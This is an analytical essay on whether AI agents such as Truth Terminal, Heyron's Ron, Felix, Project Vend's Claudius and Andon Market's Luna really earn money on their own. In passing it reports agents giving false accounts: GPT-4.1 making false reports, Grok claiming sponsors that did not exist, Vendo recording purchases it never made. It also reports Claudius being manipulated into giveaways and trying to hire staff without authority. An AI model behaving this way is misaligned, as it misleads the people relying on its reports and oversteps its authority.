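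Horowitz and Andreessen describe Truth Terminal as a chatbot that generates its content autonomously, and in the podcast they credit its marketing with the whole rise of GOAT. The order of events lends support to this claim. Andreessen was among the bot's first few dozen followers, so its popularity can't have drawn him. The hosts say the posts were so funny that people suspected a human comedian was writing them, and that Ayrey sent chat logs to show otherwise. Thousands of new joke coins appear every day and nearly all of them never gain much value, but the one named after the bot's joke reached $150 million before either the viral post or the podcast. When the bot briefly endorsed a coin called Russell on 21 October, the coin's price rose 30% within hours.

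The Russell episode shows that the bot could move a price once it was famous, but not how it became famous. A human celebrity's endorsement might have had the same effect.

The private correspondence between Andreessen and Ayrey would help to show which reading is correct. If they discussed funding before the bot asked for it in public, Protos is right that the negotiation was staged. If Andreessen made his offer in response to the posts, without Ayrey having raised the subject, the bot's writing won his support.

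The second record is the account's daily follower count between 17 June and 8 July 2024. Pirate Wires says that the account gained 8,000 followers in its first week online, but also dates its launch to July, so that week may have begun only when Andreessen became involved. If the 8,000 came in June, the writing attracted them without his help. If the account still had a few dozen followers on 7 July, as The Information's version implies, the writing attracted Andreessen, and he brought most of the others. Neither record would show whether another model could have done as well. Testing that would require swapping the model behind the account.

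On present evidence, Protos is right about who received the money and who is answerable for it. The bot's writing plausibly attracted Andreessen. The claim that its marketing created $300 million of value is much weaker, because it leaves out the grant that made the bot newsworthy, the holders who promoted their own coin, and the buyers who thought an AI had created it.

### The AI Village fundraiser

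The AI Village involved far less money but is much better documented, because its organisers streamed the agents' work to the public. Four agents, each with a computer, shared a chat room with human visitors. They ran for about two hours a day over 30 days in spring 2025 to raise money for a charity of their choice. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that they raised $1,984, of which $1,481 was for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium.

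The four agents raised $1,984 in the roughly 60 hours that the village ran, or about $33 an hour. Counting each agent's hours separately gives a total of 240 hours and $8.27 per agent per hour. Neither figure subtracts the cost of computing or the organisers' time. The agents also did not work for all of the 240 hours. GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons the organisers could not work out, and they replaced it on the 12th day.

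Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. As a human fundraiser would, it set up the first donation page and an X account that gained hundreds of followers, sent out a press release, and held a public question-and-answer session.

People intervened throughout. The organisers moderated the chat and swapped in newer models during the run. When the agents spent their time writing documents and progress trackers, the organisers urged them to do something else. The organisers asked GPT-4.1 to go to sleep because it was producing false reports about the other agents' work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to thank the donors by email but had no addresses for them, so it wrote the message and made up an address. A human had to point out that debugging would not get the email delivered because the address did not exist.

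Visitors also made the agents less productive by getting them to program games, watch cat videos and tutor someone in mathematics in Spanish. Removing the visitors might therefore have improved the agents' work but reduced their income, because the people watching were also the main source of donations.

The organisers tried something close to this a year later. They gave newer models a similar number of hours to raise money for Doctors Without Borders and closed the chat to humans. The agents raised $510, about a quarter as much (Tekofsky 2026, *More capable AI, less money raised*). AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* lists 17 donors, so the average donation was $30.

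These agents were more capable than those of 2025 and built several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. Tekofsky attributes the fall mainly to a smaller and less excited human audience, partly because the chat was closed and partly because AI agents had become familiar. If that is right, most of the 2025 total depended on an audience that came to watch an AI experiment.

But the agents also made a bad decision of their own by aiming most of their promotion at other AI agents. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. An able human fundraiser would have looked for people with money. The charity and the models also changed between the two years, so we can't divide the fall of $1,474 between the lost audience and the agents' poor choices.

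The second fundraiser is the better guide to what such agents could raise alone. But the agents didn't raise its $510 entirely on their own, because the village still had a livestream and a newsletter to bring in viewers.

### What gifts can measure

Fundraising is a job, and donations are the right measure of how well an agent does it, but the AI Village fundraiser lacked a comparison. A fair test would give a human fundraiser the same charity, tools and hours, and would not tell donors which appeals came from an AI. It would also account for gifts that people would have made anyway. If someone who usually gives $50 to Helen Keller International gives it through the agents' page instead, the agents' total rises by $50 but the charity receives no extra money.

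Gifts are much weaker evidence than sales that an agent could run a business. A customer who pays the market price could have bought the same thing elsewhere and will probably not come back if the product is bad, whereas a patron doesn't expect a product in return. Andreessen gave his $50,000 without conditions, so he would have given the same amount if the bot had never posted again.

A large gift is also weaker evidence that an agent was worth supporting than its size suggests. Matching Andreessen's grant would take about 1,700 donors giving $30 each, and each would have to decide separately to support the agent. The grant was a single decision by a very rich man, and many other bots received no grant because no such person noticed them.

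Truth Terminal's grant does show that a language model's posts, perhaps with some human selection, can help persuade a stranger to give money. A person who could do this reliably would have a valuable skill. To find out whether an agent has it, we would need to see it succeed repeatedly with people who do not know it is an AI or no longer find that interesting.

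## Online businesses credited to an agent but run with a human founder

Several founders say an agent built them a business with paying customers rather than patrons. The founders also contributed, and people disagree about whether their work was just paperwork or the main reason anyone paid.

The template for such stories is HustleGPT, Jackson Greathouse Fall's 2023 experiment with GPT-4 and $100. His X thread about it got 16 million views, according to *Non-Coder Gives OpenClaw Agent $100*. When OpenClaw came out, Robbie Houston remembered the experiment and wanted to repeat it with an agent that could use a computer by itself.

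### How Houston and Ron built Heyron

Houston earned $180,000 a year managing operations at a staffing company. 이 (2026), in *AI에 13만원 쥐어주고 “사업해봐” 시켰더니…10개월 만에 4억 벌어왔다*, reports that he wanted to leave but had children and a mortgage, and could spare only about 20 hours a week for a business. So he looked for a co-founder that would work while he was at his job or asleep. His agent, Ron, ran around the clock on his own computer, checked for new tasks every 30 minutes and reported each morning on the day before.

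Houston announced on TikTok that Ron had $100 and 90 days to make $20,000. On top of the $100, Houston paid about $200 a month for Ron's Claude subscription.

The first ideas failed. One was a TikTok shop, according to Summyt's *He Asked AI To Make Money. It Did*, an automatic summary of Houston's interview on the podcast The Koerner Office. Another was market research for small businesses, which Ron offered on the freelance marketplace Fiverr. Ron wrote the listing and Houston clicked the buttons, but the account was nearly invisible because it was new and had no reviews or advertising.

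Houston then connected Ron to his TikTok account so that it could analyse his videos, and posted a video about it. The post drew about 200 comments, most asking how to get a Ron. Ron collected the comments with a scraping tool and suggested renting out agents like itself. It also worked out how to do this safely, by running each customer's agent in a separate container on a rented server, where it could not reach the customer's own files. Houston rented four servers for about $600 a month. He did not know how to log in to a remote server, so he followed Ron's directions.

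He launched the service with another TikTok video. Ron wrote the script in the character of a raccoon. Interested viewers had to put down a $10 deposit, and 617 did. Of these, 270 later subscribed at $29 a month. The deposits alone brought in $6,170, enough to rent the four servers for ten months.

The 13 days probably leave out most of this. *Non-Coder* counts them from when Houston gave Ron the money, but Houston says in the interview that the deposits came in over two weeks, and Summyt counts the 13 days from the launch. If that is right, getting from $100 to $8,374 a month took at least four weeks, plus the time spent on the failures.

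| Part of the work | Ron | Houston |
|---|---|---|
| Product idea | Suggested market research, then hosted agents | Agreed |
| Market research | Analysed about 200 comments | Made the video that drew them |
| Technology | Designed the containers and chose the kind of server | Rented the servers and carried out the steps |
| Advertising | Wrote the launch script | Supplied the TikTok account and its viewers |
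| Deposit | No recorded part | Required $10, following advice he had come across |
| Payments | No recorded part | Connected TikTok to Stan, a sales platform for online creators |
| Later publicity | Subject of the story | Posted on social media and gave the interview |

Ron's column lists much of what a technical co-founder does, but everything that brought in customers, apart from the script, is in Houston's column. The podcast brought more publicity, and its host, Chris Koerner, had a discount code for listeners.

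### What verified revenue proves

By 5 December 2026 the business, now named Heyron, had taken $326,618, including $15,282 in the latest 30 days, and had 531 paid subscriptions. These figures come from TrustMRR, a public database of start-up revenue. A founder gives TrustMRR an API key, a code that lets the site read revenue directly from the founder's account with a payment company such as Stripe. The site's maker, Marc Lou, announced it on Product Hunt as the end of fake revenue screenshots.

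This is better evidence than screenshots. The figures are also consistent, since $15,282 divided by 531 subscriptions is $28.78, almost exactly the $29 launch price. Hundreds of people are almost certainly paying for Heyron.

But Stripe's data don't show whether customers came for Ron's product, for Houston's videos or out of curiosity about a business that an AI had started. The data also leave out computing costs and the founder's hours. The listing names Houston as the only person in the business, but payment data can't confirm that.

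Two smaller cautions apply to any figure from TrustMRR. Founders with good numbers have a reason to appear there, because a listing is free and includes a link that can lift the start-up in search results. The data can also go out of date. Listings such as TrustMRR's *FireCert* give the time of the last update, which is worth checking. TrustMRR was still displaying another start-up's figures from May 2026 after that start-up's key had expired.

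### What Houston's time was worth

Twenty hours is half of an ordinary working week, so the table includes $7,500 a month for Houston's time as a cost to Heyron, based on half of $180,000 a year. The early figures for revenue, servers and computing come from *Non-Coder*. The latest month's figure for servers and computing assumes the same cost per subscriber, $9.63, as when Heyron had 270 members.

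| | 13 days after launch | Latest 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue | $8,374 | $15,282 |
| Servers and computing | −$2,600 | −$5,113 |
| Houston's time | −$7,500 | −$7,500 |
| Remainder | −$1,726 | $2,669 |

On these assumptions, the business was losing money when it made headlines in the spring and now makes a small profit. The result depends heavily on the assumed twenty hours of work a week, which is the time Houston had available. He may have worked less or much more. If he now works on Heyron full-time, his time would cost $15,000 a month at his old salary, which is almost all of the latest revenue.

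Houston's old salary helps us judge whether Heyron was a good use of his time. If his work were only clicking buttons, we could use a clerk's wage to estimate the cost of replacing him. At $20 an hour, a clerk would cost about $1,700 a month for the same hours. A clerk could have rented the servers, but few clerks could have posted a video and got 200 replies from people who wanted the product.

### Why Heyron's revenue fell

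If sales began in March, Heyron has averaged about $36,000 a month. If they instead cover ten months, the average is about $33,000. Heyron made less than half of either amount in the latest month. At $29 each, about 1,250 subscriptions would bring in $36,000 a month, so Heyron probably had more than twice its current 531 subscriptions at its peak.

Heyron reportedly declined steadily after its early success, and cheaper competitors arrived. The competitors may not explain the decline, because a subscription business can shrink without any. If s people join each month and a fraction c of the members cancel, membership settles at s ÷ c. Suppose that a fifth of Heyron's members cancel every month (an invented figure). If Houston's videos bring in 250 new members a month, membership settles at 1,250. If people lose interest in the story and only 106 join each month, it settles at 530, even if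 the product is as good as before and no competitor charges less.

Houston could use his Stripe account to find out which explanation is right, though monthly totals wouldn't be enough. If attention faded, fewer people would have subscribed, but existing subscribers would have stayed about as long as before. If cheaper rivals were the cause, existing subscribers would also have left sooner.

Heyron's market was already crowded while it was growing. Nat Eliason, who runs a business with an OpenClaw agent named Felix, said in Bankless' *Building a Million Dollar Zero Human Company with OpenClaw* (2026) that "a hundred" services already offered hosted OpenClaw agents. The interview came out on 4 March, around the time Houston was starting. This makes fading attention the simpler explanation for Heyron's later decline, though a price war over the summer would also fit.

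Ron's lasting value to the business seems small under either explanation. If attention faded, then the revenue had depended on Houston's audience, and if cheaper rivals took the customers, then the service Ron designed was easy to copy.

### Would hosted agents have sold without the story?

Eliason and Felix had spent about a week on their own hosted-agent service, then scrapped it because Eliason thought the margins were poor and the product too similar to everyone else's. Houston launched much the same product and had 270 subscribers almost at once. Heyron's first customers had watched Ron at work and asked for one of their own, which is the obvious difference between Heyron and an anonymous competitor.

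Readers can check this on TrustMRR by looking at services that rent out the same software at a similar price, and comparing their subscriber numbers with the size of their founders' audiences. If the services whose founders have no audience have few or no subscribers, it is hard to argue that the idea of hosting agents was enough to attract customers by itself.

Such a comparison would still not be proof. Heyron's members also got templates, help with setting up their agents and a Discord community, so it may simply have been a better product. A competitor with no subscribers may have launched six months later, when fewer people needed help to install OpenClaw. Some agent businesses with no revenue have barely started. Rogue Agents' *Building in public with AI agents* (2026), for example, reported $0 at week 0. The strongest test would be to sell the same service under two names, with the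 story of Ron attached to only one.

### Felix and the "zero human company"

Eliason describes Felix's business as an attempt to build a company with no humans in it. His own account in Bankless shows that he had done a lot before the company existed. He had been programming as a hobby for about ten years and had been a productivity influencer. Over the winter he gave his OpenClaw agent better memory, voice chat and a browser extension, and wrote about it on X. Some of those articles got hundreds of thousands of views, and a photograph of the computer that ran the agent got about a million.

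Eliason gave the agent, Felix, its own X account only after that. He rewrote its core instructions to say it now ran a company and should make a million dollars. On the first night, he told it to create a product while he slept and put it on sale by morning. Felix chose to write a guide to setting up an AI agent. It produced the PDF, built a website and connected the checkout. It got stuck only because it lacked the right Stripe keys, which Eliason supplied when he woke up.

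By early March the guide had brought in about $41,000, roughly half of the company's revenue of almost $80,000 since the start of February. At $29 a copy, that is about 1,400 sales.

Felix did a great deal here. It wrote a guide, built a shop for it and had it ready to sell in one night, which few people could do. Eliason says he told Felix only to make something it could finish on its own, and that Felix chose the product almost entirely by itself. Felix has also turned down some of his ideas. When Eliason proposed a vending machine as a publicity stunt, Felix objected that it would cost up to $10,000 and that the money would earn more in the businesses they already had.

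But the guide explained how to get an agent to work as well as Felix did, and Eliason had spent weeks working that out in front of a large audience. Readers of his articles were already asking him how he had done it. So both the guide's content and the demand for it came largely from his work setting up Felix.

Publicity continued to matter after the launch. When Eliason talked about Felix on another podcast, sales jumped and so many emails came in that Felix began to miss some, so he and Felix created two more agents, one for customer support and one for sales. The support agent passes difficult cases to Felix, and those Felix can't solve go to Eliason.

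Besides selling products, Felix earns trading fees from a crypto token that someone in the crypto community launched after Eliason's articles went viral. Eliason says he holds none of the token and treats the money as Felix's. Some of the crypto can pay for the agents' computing, which is the company's largest running cost, so people betting on the token may be covering part of that cost.

The total kept rising, and Mixergy's *How Nat Eliason’s OpenClaw earned $177,417* puts it at nearly $200,000 after about two months. Accounts differ in whom they credit. The show notes of The Next New Thing, a podcast that interviewed both Felix and Eliason, describe an agent running its own business. Mixergy names Eliason as the operator and says he is building Claw Mart, an online shop for ready-made agent skills. On Bankless, Claw Mart was described as one of Felix's products.

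### The postcard agent and its 17 clients

Human help mattered even more in another story from The Koerner Office, about an OpenClaw agent that supposedly made $8,000 a month. According to ClawBeat's *An OpenClaw Agent ‘Made $8K/mo.’ A Human Closed All 17 Clients* (2026), the agent ran on a Mac mini and sent 350 postcards to find prospective clients for an existing marketing agency. A human salesperson then closed all 17 deals, and the agency did the work the clients paid for.

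ClawBeat's article is an AI-generated summary of a critical essay by Automation Labs, which responded to the podcast. Its account of who did what is therefore third-hand, and the original interview might describe a larger role for the agent.

If the summary is accurate, the $8,000 a month is the agency's revenue, about $470 per client. The agent's campaign cost some $20 in computing and $400 in postage, or only about $25 for each client won. The agent's earnings are better measured by what the agency would have paid someone else to find the same prospects. If it normally paid a tenth of the first month's fees for an introduction (again an invented figure), the agent earned a one-time $800.

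In the postcard business, people did the selling and then kept doing the work each month, so the revenue would have stopped soon after they stopped working. With Heyron, by contrast, Houston's agent delivered a product that ran largely by itself once customers had arrived.

### Why accounts need a person

Houston and Eliason did some things that no agent could have done in its own name. Heyron's agents, for example, can create a Fiverr profile for a customer, but the customer has to supply the details for form W-9, which people in the United States use to give their taxpayer number to whoever pays them.

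Laws against money laundering require banks to identify their customers. An American bank must collect a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, plus a date of birth if the customer is a person. A company can hold an account, but people have to own and run the company.

Payment processors also have a commercial reason to want a seller they can pursue for money. When a buyer disputes a charge, the money normally comes back out of the seller's account, but if the seller has vanished, the processor may have to bear the loss. It could not recover that loss from an AI agent, because an agent owns nothing that a court could seize.

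Platforms also worry about fraud. OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content, asks every creator for government identification, proof of address and a selfie, according to IBTimes UK's *21-Year-Old Texas Student Builds AI OnlyFans Model Using $400 MacBook*. The article covers a viral claim that a student earned $43,000 there in a month with an AI-generated woman named Maya. Users on X doubted the claim because an invented person could not pass the checks, and nobody has confirmed that the student or the account exists. In the story, one subscriber sent $1,847 believing Maya was real. The possibility of complaints from subscribers like him gives a platform good reason to record each creator's real name.

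Because of these rules, some trials supply the accounts in advance. For example, Bottleneck Labs provided a bank account, a payment card and an email address in *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*.

### The founders' best case

Founders can argue from this that their own part was clerical. Ron came up with the business, designed the technology and wrote the advertisement. Houston could not have secretly done the technical work, because he did not know how. He agreed to things and clicked where Ron told him to, often on websites that would not have accepted an agent as a customer. The argument is even stronger for Felix, because the guide would have gone on sale without any intervention if Eliason had left the Stripe keys in a file the evening before. On this view the founder is necessary but easy to replace, like the signer of the payment form.

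This argument is good for the accounts, the servers and the clicking, but bad for the audience. Houston's own failures are the closest thing to a test. On Fiverr he had the same agent and did the same clicking, but his TikTok viewers played no part, and the business failed. When his viewers were involved, he got 617 deposits in two weeks. The product also changed, so this is far from a controlled experiment, but the result is what we would expect if the audience mattered more than the clerical help.

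However, Houston was also on TikTok when the TikTok shop failed, so an audience was not enough without something it wanted to buy. Ron deserves some credit for suggesting the right product. How much is debatable, because about 200 people had just left comments, most of them asking for it, and Houston could have read those himself. But he could not have built the product himself. Without Ron he would have had to hire a developer, and the developer's fee is probably a better guide to what Ron added than the $326,618 that Heyron has taken in since.

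## Shops run by AI companies: Project Vend and Andon Market

Houston and Eliason wanted to make money, and most of their customers came through them. Anthropic and Andon Labs set up shops mainly to study the agents, so they published many of the mistakes and rescues as well as the sales. The shops also sell ordinary goods, such as snacks and candles, whose market prices are easy to check.

### Project Vend before and after

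In the first phase of Project Vend, in spring 2025, an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop, a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout, lost money. According to Anthropic, the steepest loss came from tungsten cubes, a novelty item that Claudius bought in quantity and priced below cost. Claudius also let customers talk it into discounts. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

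Anthropic reports in its account of the second phase that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by December 2025. But by then the two companies had changed almost everything about the shop.

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 |
| Instructions | Make a profit and avoid bankruptcy | Also check costs and delivery times before quoting a price |
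| Customer records | The agent's own notes | Software that tracks customers, suppliers and orders |
| Stock records | Purchase cost not always visible | Purchase cost always visible |
| Web access | Search | Better search, plus a browser for comparing suppliers |
| Payment | Venmo and self-checkout | Also links that collect payment before the agent orders |
| Other tools | Email and price changes | Also feedback forms and reminders |
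| Agents | Claudius | Claudius, a manager called Seymour Cash and a merchandise agent called Clothius |
| Equipment | Fridge, baskets and tablet | Also a laser engraving machine that Andon Labs bought |
| Sites | One in San Francisco | Two machines in San Francisco, plus New York and London |
| Customers | Constantly asking for discounts | Increasingly tired of asking |

The model is only one of the changes listed in this table. The phases were also not clearly separated, because the companies kept adjusting the shop throughout. Anthropic does not report running the old model with the new tools, or the new model with the old tools, in its own offices. The profits could therefore have come mostly from better models, better tools or easier customers.

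Easier customers alone could make a large difference. Suppose that customers ask for 100 discounts a month, the agent grants half of them, and each costs the shop $10. The shop loses $500 a month. If the customers get bored and ask only 40 times, it loses $200, although the agent is exactly as easy to persuade as before. (These numbers are invented.)

Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius look up costs and delivery times before it answered a request. Its prices went up and its promised delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. People wrote this rule after watching the agent make mistakes, so some of the credit belongs to them. But the agent had to follow the rule, and an older model might have done so less reliably.

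Seymour Cash, the manager responsible for setting sales targets and approving financial decisions, seems to have helped much less. After it started, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have started making money in spite of its manager.

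The newer models probably made some difference. In phase one, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes but was offering them again within days, a lapse that a better model should avoid. But we can't tell from the shop's results how large the difference was. Simulations such as Vending-Bench 2, in which different models run the same imaginary business, are better for measuring it.

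The profits were also small compared with the work behind them. In one message, Seymour Cash gave a sales target of $15,000 for the quarter, reported sales of $2,649 so far, and forbade margins under 50%. Meeting that target at a 50% margin would have produced a profit of $2,500 a month before other costs. Anthropic gives no figure for computing or the hours its staff and Andon Labs put in, but a few days of an engineer's time could use up a month of that profit.

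### How people rescued the agents

Anthropic writes that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support" in phase two. Much of this support was routine. Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. People delivered the goods and filled the shelves in three cities, and two people gave sales advice. In phase one, Andon Labs had acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

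Other help from people was harder to plan for. An engineer asked the shop to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash proposed a contract for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, under which one side would pay the other the difference if the market price moved. The agents dropped the plan only when another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The direct financial risk was small (a rise to 80 cents a pound would have cost the shop $60), but the legal risk could have been much greater.

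While staff were voting on a name for the manager agent, one employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir was now the actual chief executive. The project's overseers had to put Seymour Cash back in charge.

When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

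In the onion and chief executive cases, some people led the agents into trouble and others got them out. Counting only the rescues would exaggerate how much the business needed people, since nobody would have had to stop the onion contract if someone hadn't proposed it.

### Customers who worked against the agent

Anthropic's employees lost interest in tricking Claudius, so the company let Wall Street Journal reporters test the setups from both phases in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, the reporters "systematically manipulated" the agent into giving away its entire stock. It is unclear how much money each setup lost, so the improved one may have resisted manipulation better.

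These reporters were not typical shoppers, because they would get a better story if the vending machine lost money. But a competent human shopkeeper would not have given them everything for free, however hard they tried. The loss required both the reporters' persistence and the agent's tendency to accommodate customers, which Anthropic attributes to the model's training to be helpful.

Later agents have resisted some similar tricks. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes a trial in which about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. One used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead, but Vendo rejected it. Vendo had more trouble with the number of requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before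 the event.

### What Andon Market earns

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop that Luna manages, is a harder test than an office fridge because it must pay rent and wages. It opened on 10 April 2026, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

Reports from the first two weeks conflict. *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) quotes co-founder Axel Backlund as saying of Luna on 22 April that "now she is making a profit". The next day, Bloomberg published *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), and a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, puts the shop's loss at about $13,000. Both statements could be true if Backlund meant only that Luna was selling goods for more than they cost.

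Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. This is plausible only if it refers to profit on the goods rather than to sales. If the two full-time employees earn $20 an hour each (an assumed wage), rent and wages come to about $14,400 a month, or $480 a day. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna gives a target margin in the mid-30s per cent. At a 35% margin, the shop would have to sell about $1,430 worth of goods a day to make $500 on them, and this leaves out computing costs. Press reports in the spring put the shop's total sales up to then at about $2,000.

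Luna expected to turn a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. They were right, and by September 2026 Luna's initial $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, with revenue far below even the cost of running the model. These figures come from the news site SFGate, which visited the store and is quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

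The size of the shop's loss depends on who paid the rent, which comes to $37,500 for five months. Luna told Sherwood News that the shop's margin has to cover it. But according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Felix Johnson, who leads the staff in the shop, said that rent and operations were covered for three years. If the rent came out of Luna's budget, it accounts for nearly all of the missing $40,000. If Andon Labs paid it separately, the shop used up about $77,500 in five months. Some of that money probably went into stock and furniture that still have value, so the loss would be smaller than the spending.

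Johnson also told Axios, "We're not pushing sales." A shop earns less than it could when its staff aren't trying to sell, so Luna's shop might lose less money with keener employees.

### Are there really no human decision-makers?

Lukas Petersson, the other co-founder of Andon Labs, says its shops and cafés have no human "decision-makers", only humans who do physical work. Luna seems to make most of the everyday decisions. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the opening, Luna lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreements with artists, and changes to the staff schedule, and says no human approved them first.

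Luna refers other decisions to people. It told Sherwood News that it asks a board of advisers at Andon Labs to approve changes to opening hours, large purchases and new policies, and that one of the advisers handles certain financial approvals.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Products, prices and ordinary orders | Luna |
| Hiring | Luna interviews and selects, but Andon Labs is the legal employer |
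| Staff schedules | Luna, though people arrange the pay when it cancels a shift |
| Opening hours, large purchases and policies | Luna proposes and Andon Labs approves |
| Premises, permits and starting capital | Andon Labs |

Much of this comes from Luna, and a language model's description of its own work is not always reliable. Luna's voice agent told the Sherwood News reporter it would call back, although it can't make outgoing calls. SFGate's reporter claims nearly the opposite, that people have to rubber-stamp anything Luna decides. A log of decisions and approvals would show which account is more accurate. When someone on the forum Hacker News asked for one, Luna gave a few examples instead.

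People also correct decisions that are nominally Luna's. Luna kept reordering bottled water until an adviser, Leah Stamm, asked it to think about whether the shop needed any. It then cancelled the order and offered free tap water. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that in August 2026 Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written.

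The people in the shop use their own judgement too. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", according to Slashdot. When Luna tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores the instruction to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to pick up a loose coaster that is really an electrical cover. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility about time off.

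Staff have done the same at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. Its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. Staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, adds that the baristas display Mona's strangest purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, so even a bad order can add to the café's appeal.

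Petersson's claim is therefore fair if it means that an agent chooses the stock and sets the prices, but it is wrong about the business as a whole. Andon Labs promises in its launch post for the shop, quoted by Lichtenberg, that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and it can keep that promise only if a person can overrule the agent.

### Customers who come to see an AI

Andon Market advertises its AI manager. Its website calls the shop San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique and displays coverage from the New York Times, USA Today and NBC News. Luna admitted in its April post that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI, and said that curiosity would not sustain a three-year lease.

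SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) predicted that the shop's most likely buyers would be tourists who wanted a mug or T-shirt with its logo. Such sales would be poor evidence of whether Luna could run a shop that nobody had heard of.

Even with front-page coverage, curiosity has not brought in enough buyers. SFGate's reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. On the day IEEE Spectrum spoke to the clerk, two people came in during the first hour or so of his shift. Both took free pins and stickers but bought nothing.

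The shop may still be worth its losses to Andon Labs. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it beyond marketing the company, and admits that writing about it helps that marketing. In September Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand their businesses to agents. If the shop's fame attracts customers to Pion, the income from them will not appear in Luna's accounts.

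### Radio stations before and after publicity

Andon Labs' radio stations show the effect of attention more clearly. The company gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each an internet station, $20 to start, and instructions to develop a personality and turn a profit. For months, almost nobody listened. According to Barrett Media (2026), the four stations made a total of a few hundred dollars in roughly six months, and the only real sponsorship was a $45 deal that Gemini secured.

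The sponsor was a start-up that wanted repeated mentions on air, according to Android Authority's *Gemini, Claude, and ChatGPT were asked to run a radio station* (2026). Gemini deserves credit for making the deal. But almost nobody heard the advertisement, so the start-up was probably paying mostly for the novelty of sponsoring an AI, which makes it largely a patron on the definitions used here. Antena 3's *Patru modele AI și-au făcut propriile posturi de radio* reports that Gemini also thanked a listener on air for a $3 donation, and that all four stations spent their income on more songs. Grok boasted about sponsors that did not exist.

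Andon Labs publicised the stations on 14 May 2026. Shimabukuro (2026), who wrote with the help of ChatGPT, gives the company's figures from then to 7 July. The last column is revenue divided by listening hours.

| Station's model | Listening hours | Revenue | Revenue per listening hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 | 24 cents |
| Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 | 20 cents |
| GPT | 4,300 | $586 | 14 cents |
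| Grok | 2,400 | $505 | 21 cents |
| All four | 27,600 | $5,701 | 21 cents |

If "a few hundred dollars" means $300, the stations made about $50 a month before the publicity and about $3,200 a month after it. Andon Labs also gave listeners a way to phone in, which may explain some of the rise. But the agents are unlikely to have become sixty times better at business in a few weeks, so most of the increase was probably due to the people who publicized the stations.

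The differences between the stations are better evidence about the agents. All four had the same instructions, starting capital and launch, yet Claude's station earned more than four times as much as GPT's. Claude often acknowledged individual listeners, while GPT engaged with them less. Each model ran only one station, so luck may have played a part, and Andon Labs paused Grok's station when its broadcasts deteriorated. But the gap suggests that publicity brought the listeners and the agents' behaviour affected how long they stayed.

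### Removing people could raise earnings

The new listeners also caused problems. One paid Grok a dollar, and Grok treated this person as a major sponsor and named them 131 times. Another got Gemini to play a Nazi marching song, and Gemini later apologised. Incidents like these will make it harder for a station to attract real sponsors.

Because people can lower an agent's earnings as well as raise them, what it earns without them could be higher or lower than what it earns with them. Suppose that an agent runs a shop for a month with these results, all invented:

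| Source of profit or loss | With people's involvement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The agent's own mistakes | −$300 | −$300 |
| Repairs by staff | +$200 | $0 |
| Curious buyers | +$400 | $0 |
| Pranksters | −$900 | $0 |
| Total | $400 | $700 |

Staff and curious buyers add $600 here, but the pranksters cost $900, so the agent would earn $300 more without any of them. Removing only the staff would reduce the profit to $200, while removing only the pranksters would raise it to $1,300. A report that the agent made $400 "with human help" would be accurate, but readers would probably wrongly conclude that it would make less without people.

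It is hard to keep the curious buyers without the pranksters, because the same publicity attracts both. If customers didn't know the seller was an AI, most of both groups would probably stay away. They are often the same people. One visitor told Axios he had come to Andon Market to test the system's limits. He tried to bargain with Luna over a $75 hoodie, but Luna barely lowered the price.

The tungsten cubes that lost so much money in phase one of Project Vend began with a light-hearted request from an Anthropic employee. In phase two, Clothius sold some kinds of cube at a profit, which became much easier after Andon Labs bought the engraving machine. Luna now stocks the cubes too, buying them for $162 each and pricing them at $225.

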